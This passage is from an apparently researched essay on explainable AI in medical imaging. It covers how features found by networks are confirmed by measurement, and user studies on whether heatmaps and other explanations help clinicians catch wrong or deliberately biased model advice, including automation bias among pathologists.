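These studies rarely report failed guesses, but one study of the retina does. Ophthalmologists do not recognise a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina, but networks can. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained such a network, studied visualisations of its decisions and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ. They then measured all 14 in an independent set of images, and nine showed a significant difference. They repeated those nine measurements on another new dataset and found five of the differences again. In male eyes, the network of blood vessels was longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper quadrant nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

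At a significance level of 5%, chance alone would produce fewer than one false positive on average in 14 tests, so most of the nine differences were probably real in the first dataset. The four that were not found again in the second dataset may have been specific to the first, or too small to detect in the second. The five that were found again are not independent of one another, because a vessel network with more branches will usually also have more branching points and a greater total length.

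The team then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists identified a patient's sex no better than chance, and afterwards they did significantly better. Teaching is an excellent way to test a name because other people must be able to learn and apply the description. The improvement shows that the features carry information about sex, though the network could still rely mostly on something else.

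Zaritsky and colleagues pushed a melanoma cell's latent code towards the high-risk class (tumours that spread readily) and redrew the cell. The redrawn cell showed exaggerated pseudopodia (extensions of the cell surface) and increased light scattering. To check this interpretation, the team examined live cells that switched spontaneously between low-risk and high-risk states. Comparing a cell with itself removes differences between tumours, dishes and microscopes. But the classifier's score defined the two states, so the comparison links these properties to the classifier and not directly to the ability to spread.

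*Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement* (Rotem et al., 2024) studies a classifier that rates the quality of embryos for in vitro fertilisation. Its method, DISCOVER, learns to encode each image as a set of numbers, each of which should control a separate visual property that affects the classifier. Experts then name the properties by looking at redrawn embryos. Rotem and colleagues confirmed by measurement that some of the numbers track properties embryologists already know, and they also found properties that nobody had explicitly measured. Naming is easier here than with synapses because embryologists already judge quality by eye and know many of the features a good classifier should use.

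### Confirming a proposed feature

Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*, treat an explanation as a hypothesis that connects something inside the model to the physical sample and that an experiment on the sample could refute. In their example, a network trained on infrared microscope images produced an activation map. They hypothesised that high activation corresponds to tumour and associated structures, and stained the tissue to check. By this standard, "the network uses the cleft" is not yet an explanation, because no measurement of synapses could contradict it, whereas "clefts are brighter when the transmitter is acetylcholine" is a claim about the sample that measurements could have contradicted.

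Researchers should write down the feature, the expected direction of the difference and the measurement method before anyone examines the new images. They should also report every candidate feature they tried, as Delavari and colleagues did, so that readers can tell whether five confirmed features came from six candidates or sixty.

The next step is to measure the feature in new samples, with the annotators blind to the class. The samples should come from different animals or patients, since more images of the same fly would share any peculiarity of its staining. There must also be enough samples to detect a subtle difference. With 62 glutamate and 75 GABA synapses, a study would detect a difference of half a standard deviation about 83% of the time, but a fifth of a standard deviation only about 21% of the time. Failing to confirm a subtle feature in a small sample is therefore only weak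 evidence against it.

A successful measurement shows only that the feature differs between the classes. To test whether the network uses the feature, researchers could brighten only the cleft in real images, much like the colour test on the skin-cancer classifiers. Finding out whether the biology produces the feature requires altering the sample, for example by genetically switching the transmitter that a neuron makes and checking whether its clefts change. Eckstein and colleagues caution that their attribution method can identify correlations between features and labels but not causes. In patients such experiments are often impossible, because researchers cannot move a tumour away from the fat to see whether the patient lives longer.

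The next step is to measure how much of the network's performance the named features recover. One way, used by Narayanaswamy and colleagues in 2020, is to train a second classifier on the discovered features and compare it with the original. Both should classify the same images, because equal accuracy alone does not show that they use the same cue. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on a two-class task. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of the images. If they agree on 95%, they make mostly the same mistakes, which is much better evidence that the measured features, or something closely tied to them, account for the network's predictions. A correct list of features should also predict the classifier's mistakes, which is why the Kenyon cells are useful.

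Researchers could also test the network on a matched set of synapses with different transmitters but the same cleft brightness, T-bar darkness and vesicle size. If its accuracy fell to chance, the three features, or others that vary with them, would account for its performance. If its accuracy stayed near 87%, most of the explanation would still be missing. The matched synapses it classified correctly would then be the best images for generating new counterfactuals, because the named features cannot explain those predictions.

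## Whether explanations help or mislead the people who use them

Most people who see explanations in their work are trying to make a decision, not name a feature. A doctor with one patient's image, a model's diagnosis and perhaps a heatmap has to decide within minutes whether to accept the diagnosis. Advocates hope the heatmap will improve doctors' decisions, increase their trust in the model and help them notice when it is faulty. These are separate outcomes, and more trust can make faults harder to notice, because doctors may check a trusted model less carefully.

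To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to test a model's advice both with and without the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of these had no comparison condition. In a better-designed study from the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The map added 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The review nevertheless counts this study among those that found a positive effect on decisions.

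With that caution, the review's counts for studies that measured each outcome explicitly were:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The outcome that matters most for safety has the fewest studies and the least favourable results. The evidence is also weak overall, because 33 of the 51 studies included ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 as having a high risk of bias. A second review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), reports less encouraging results for decisions. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that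 they made it worse.

### More agreement can look like better judgement

Explanations can raise doctors' accuracy without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose a doctor chooses between two diagnoses and the model is right in a share $q$ of cases. The doctor accepts the model's advice with probability $r$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong. The doctor's accuracy is then

$$A = q\,r + (1-q)(1-w)$$

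If an explanation makes a doctor 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, the doctor's accuracy changes by $0.05\,(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the share of cases the model gets right. If the model is right 80% of the time, the doctor gains 3 percentage points just by agreeing more often, but accuracy falls if the model is right less than half the time. Studies therefore need to report how often people accept wrong advice as well as their overall accuracy.

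*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for features dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The system names each feature it finds and outlines its location. This explanation is more informative than an ordinary heatmap because the doctor does not have to guess which property of the outlined area matters.

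In one study, 116 clinicians tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first without help, then with an AI system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

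The diagnosis alone clearly helped. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Overall agreement with the system rose by 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 4.2). On the cases the system got wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points (−1.2 to 10.9). Because that interval includes zero, the experiment can't establish that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept errors, but it also gives no sign that they made clinicians less likely to.

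A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a significant accuracy gain of 2.8 points over a system without explanations. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the gain amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per person. By the formula, slightly greater agreement with a system that is usually right would produce a gain of about the same size. Eye tracking showed more fixations when dermatologists disagreed with the system, which the study interprets as greater mental effort. If disagreeing takes more effort, tired or hurried doctors may disagree less often.

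The effect of the same advice can also depend on the kind of explanation that comes with it. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI assistant. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw a box around the supposed abnormality, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the proposed disease for comparison.

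When the advice was correct, physicians shown boxes made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown comparison images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The second difference was not significant, but the experiment had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a moderate one. Physicians shown boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether or not it was correct. But the kind of explanation had no significant effect on how confident physicians felt or how useful they found the advice, so asking them about an explanation may not reveal how it affects them.

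The boxes in this experiment came from radiologists, not from an attribution method, so the results concern how people respond to tidy, well-placed explanations. Real heatmaps are usually messier. All the physicians received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

### Trust in the model

Explanations have a more consistent effect on trust. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians' trust in the system rose by 18% when they saw explanations (95% confidence interval 14% to 22%), and their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% (9% to 16%). Familiarity could account for some of this, because every clinician saw the explanations in the last phase. But the increases are large compared with the change in accuracy, and greater confidence without greater accuracy is not clearly good for patients.

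Clinicians' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the system's diagnosis. Their average trust rating was 7.55 when it matched their own and 4.80 when it didn't. When the diagnoses matched, trust barely correlated (0.09) with how much the system's reasons overlapped with the clinician's. In the last phase, the system also displayed its certainty, but trust was almost the same for confident predictions (6.95) as for uncertain ones (6.96).

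Studies of pathologists have mostly measured opinions. Evans and colleagues (2022) showed pathologists and neuropathologists a tool that highlighted the image areas behind a high-confidence or low-confidence prediction. According to *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, 70% agreed that the explanations increased their trust, about 10% disagreed and the rest were undecided. This is good evidence that many pathologists like such explanations, but it doesn't show whether the tool deserved the extra trust.

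Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked all 15 pathologists at a German university hospital to rate five kinds of heatmap for prostate cancer grading. Most found the heatmaps helpful, and Grad-CAM++ received the best ratings. Another of the five, Guided Backpropagation, fails the weight-scrambling test, which the pathologists could not have known from the slides. The team had chosen ten slides that the model graded mostly correctly, so the pathologists had little chance to learn whether the heatmaps would help them spot the model's mistakes.

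A study that asks experts to rate explanations can easily include the model's mistakes. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) had three haematopathologists rate Grad-CAM maps for 150 microscope images, sampled to include both correct and incorrect predictions. They rated each map before learning the true cell type. Each rated a different 50 images, though, so the study can't show whether two experts would rate the same map alike.

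*Factors influencing the effectiveness* cites two studies in which clinicians' trust or understanding decreased when the system explained incorrect advice. It rightly treats this as a desirable result, since trust should fall when the model is wrong. But Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

### Deliberately biased models

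In an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The experiment randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist.

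Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. HealthDay News reported these changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
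| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when explanations were shown (2.2 from the table's rounded figures), a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but even a real gain of 2.3 points would recover only a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may need training with explanations, and that images may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing. The second suggestion seems especially plausible for a bias based on age. If a network infers age from an X-ray, the image explanation might highlight the bones. A clinician would then have to guess that something about the bones affected the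 prediction, connect it with age, and realise that the model was giving age too much weight, while trying to diagnose the patient.

The user study of planted cues described earlier supports this, since participants clearly rejected the faulty dog classifier only when they knew about possible cues and the explanation named them. Other experiments covered by Ud Din and colleagues are also discouraging. In one, researchers deliberately selected wrong predictions, and clinicians accepted 86% of them. In another, with 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

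The only two studies with a clearly positive result on safety used explanations designed to counter blind acceptance. One deliberately added friction to using the system, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as in a court case. Contrasting explanations are promising because a heatmap normally accompanies only the diagnosis that the model ranks highest, so a doctor who sees only the evidence for pneumonia gets no help in considering heart failure.

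Explanations given as text instead of images can also mislead users. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists used advice from a large language model. The radiologists performed best at diagnosis when the advice included step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Fluent text may also fail to describe the computation that produced the advice, as a heatmap can.

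### Pathologists and wrong estimates

AI advice can mislead experts even in studies that do not test explanations. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert assessed 20 images alone, then assessed the same images at least two weeks later with a real detection model's estimate. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

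The model's estimates reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common sequencing method. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the model. They call this share, about 7%, the automation bias rate. In another 29 assessments, a correct estimate from the model led an expert to switch from wrong to right.

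The average error fell even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, probably because the experts roughly averaged their own first estimates with the AI's. In a statistical model of their final answers, their first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI estimate had a weight of 0.44. Suppose an image contains 22% tumour cells, an expert alone estimates 15%, and the AI estimates 40%. If the expert then answers 27%, about midway between the two estimates, the error falls from 7 points to 5, but the answer is now on the wrong side of the threshold.

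The denominator of the 7% figure includes assessments in which no harmful switch was possible, because the model was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher among the others. But experts can give different answers to the same image two weeks apart even without advice, so some of the 38 switches might have happened anyway. The study had no second unaided round to measure how many.

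In every assisted assessment, Rosbach and colleagues showed the model's estimate together with example images and the cells it had detected, so their results can't show whether these explanations caused some of the harmful switches or prevented others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful switches from 7% to 3.5%, researchers would need about 640 independent assessments with explanations and 640 without. Assessments by the same expert are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

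Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but increased the weight of the AI estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the model less. Both findings matter for explanations because reading a heatmap critically takes time and knowledge of the tissue.

### From diagnosis to discovery

Unlike someone making a diagnosis, a biologist studying how a mutation changes neurons doesn't need to decide whether to accept the network's answer for a particular image, because she already knows which neurons carry the mutation. She needs an explanation that leads her to a feature she can measure in new cells. None of the diagnostic experiments tested whether explanations do this, so their results could overstate or understate how useful explanations are to her.

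Mistakes usually do less harm in the laboratory than in the clinic. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, the patient may get the wrong treatment, while a biologist who pursues a wrong idea about vesicle size loses the time spent measuring vesicles. Explanations can help the biologist even if most of them are wrong. If one suggestion in five leads to a real difference and each takes a week to check, she can expect to find a real difference about every five weeks. She can also compare hundreds of explanations before choosing what to measure, whereas a doctor has to make a decision about the patient at hand. Poor results in the clinic therefore don't mean that explanations are useless for discovery.

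Doctors can check a map against what they expect to see, but a biologist studying a subtle mutation has no such expectation, so almost any highlighted structure can suggest an explanation. Chanda and colleagues call the step from "where" to "why" the interpretability gap. A person who finds a familiar feature in the highlighted area tends to assume that the model used it. The biologist may find several candidates there, and a mistaken choice can go uncorrected for years if nobody measures the chosen feature.

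The closest evidence comes from studies in which experts had to put differences into words. Dermatologists who described pairs of counterfactual skin images suggested a colour effect, which a separate test confirmed. Ophthalmologists who learned measured differences between male and female retinas became better at telling them apart. Neither result shows how much the explanations contributed, because no comparison group spent the same time and effort looking for features in ordinary labelled images.

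In a randomised experiment, researchers could plant a subtle change in cell images, train a network on them, and give some biologists heatmaps, others counterfactual pairs and others only the labelled images. They would count how many in each group named the change correctly and how many confidently named something else. If 20% succeeded with only labelled images and 50% with counterfactual pairs, about 39 biologists per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times the size of a typical clinician study, but the participants wouldn't need to be specialists in one disease.

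### Should explanations be required?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that medicine should rely on thorough validation of models instead of explanations of individual predictions. As Chanda and colleagues summarise the argument, testing a model on data from its own hospital and from others can address doubts about its reliability without the problems that explanations introduce. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also objects to explaining opaque models after training when the stakes are high, partly because users have to work out for themselves what the explanations mean. She prefers models that are understandable by design.

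Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is needed but reply that doctors also need explanations that close the gap, to build justified trust in a reliable system and make better diagnoses. Their experiment supports only part of this, because trust rose but accuracy didn't rise significantly, and the clinicians trusted uncertain predictions as much as confident ones. The later gain of 2.8 points is more favourable, but it doesn't show whether the dermatologists became better at recognising errors.

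Others defend explanations as a way to find a model's faults. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, state that explanations let physicians detect when a model relies on artefacts or institutional biases. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* likewise describes attention maps as a way for pathologists to audit a model. The experiment with biased models is strong evidence against relying on doctors to find such faults during routine diagnosis, at least with the usual heatmaps and without training.

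This evidence counts less against audits by people who are looking for faults. An auditor can compare maps across hundreds of patients, blank out the suspicious region, retrain the model or collect new data. When maps for a melanoma network unexpectedly marked lymphocytes as relevant, for instance, its developers had something specific to investigate. A doctor who notices the same thing in one patient can only decide whether to ignore the prediction.

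Validation at another hospital can also miss a confounder that is present everywhere, as the growth pattern in the lung cancer study may have been. Researchers have to suspect such a confounder before they can test for it, and explanations can raise that suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour as saying that progress will take "a lot of discussion with experts across disciplines". Such discussion could usefully identify possible confounders, provided someone then tests them.

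A validated model may also fail to help in practice. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during real shifts. The physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Testing the model alone could not have shown this, so validation should include the doctors who will use it.

The law adds pressure to provide explanations, but sources describe its requirements differently. Chanda and colleagues write that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires algorithmic decisions to be interpretable by the people who use them. Borra and colleagues describe the regulation more broadly, writing that it and the US Food and Drug Administration's plans emphasise transparency, documentation and human oversight. A heatmap beside every diagnosis adds little oversight if doctors can't use it to recognise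 a wrong prediction, even though it might look like compliance.

Present evidence supports requiring audits and trials more than it supports requiring a heatmap with every prediction. A developer who wants to show heatmaps to doctors could be asked to run a randomised trial in which doctors receive the same advice with or without heatmaps, and some of the advice is deliberately wrong. If the heatmaps made doctors accept more of the wrong advice, the developer could still use them in the audit but not show them to doctors.
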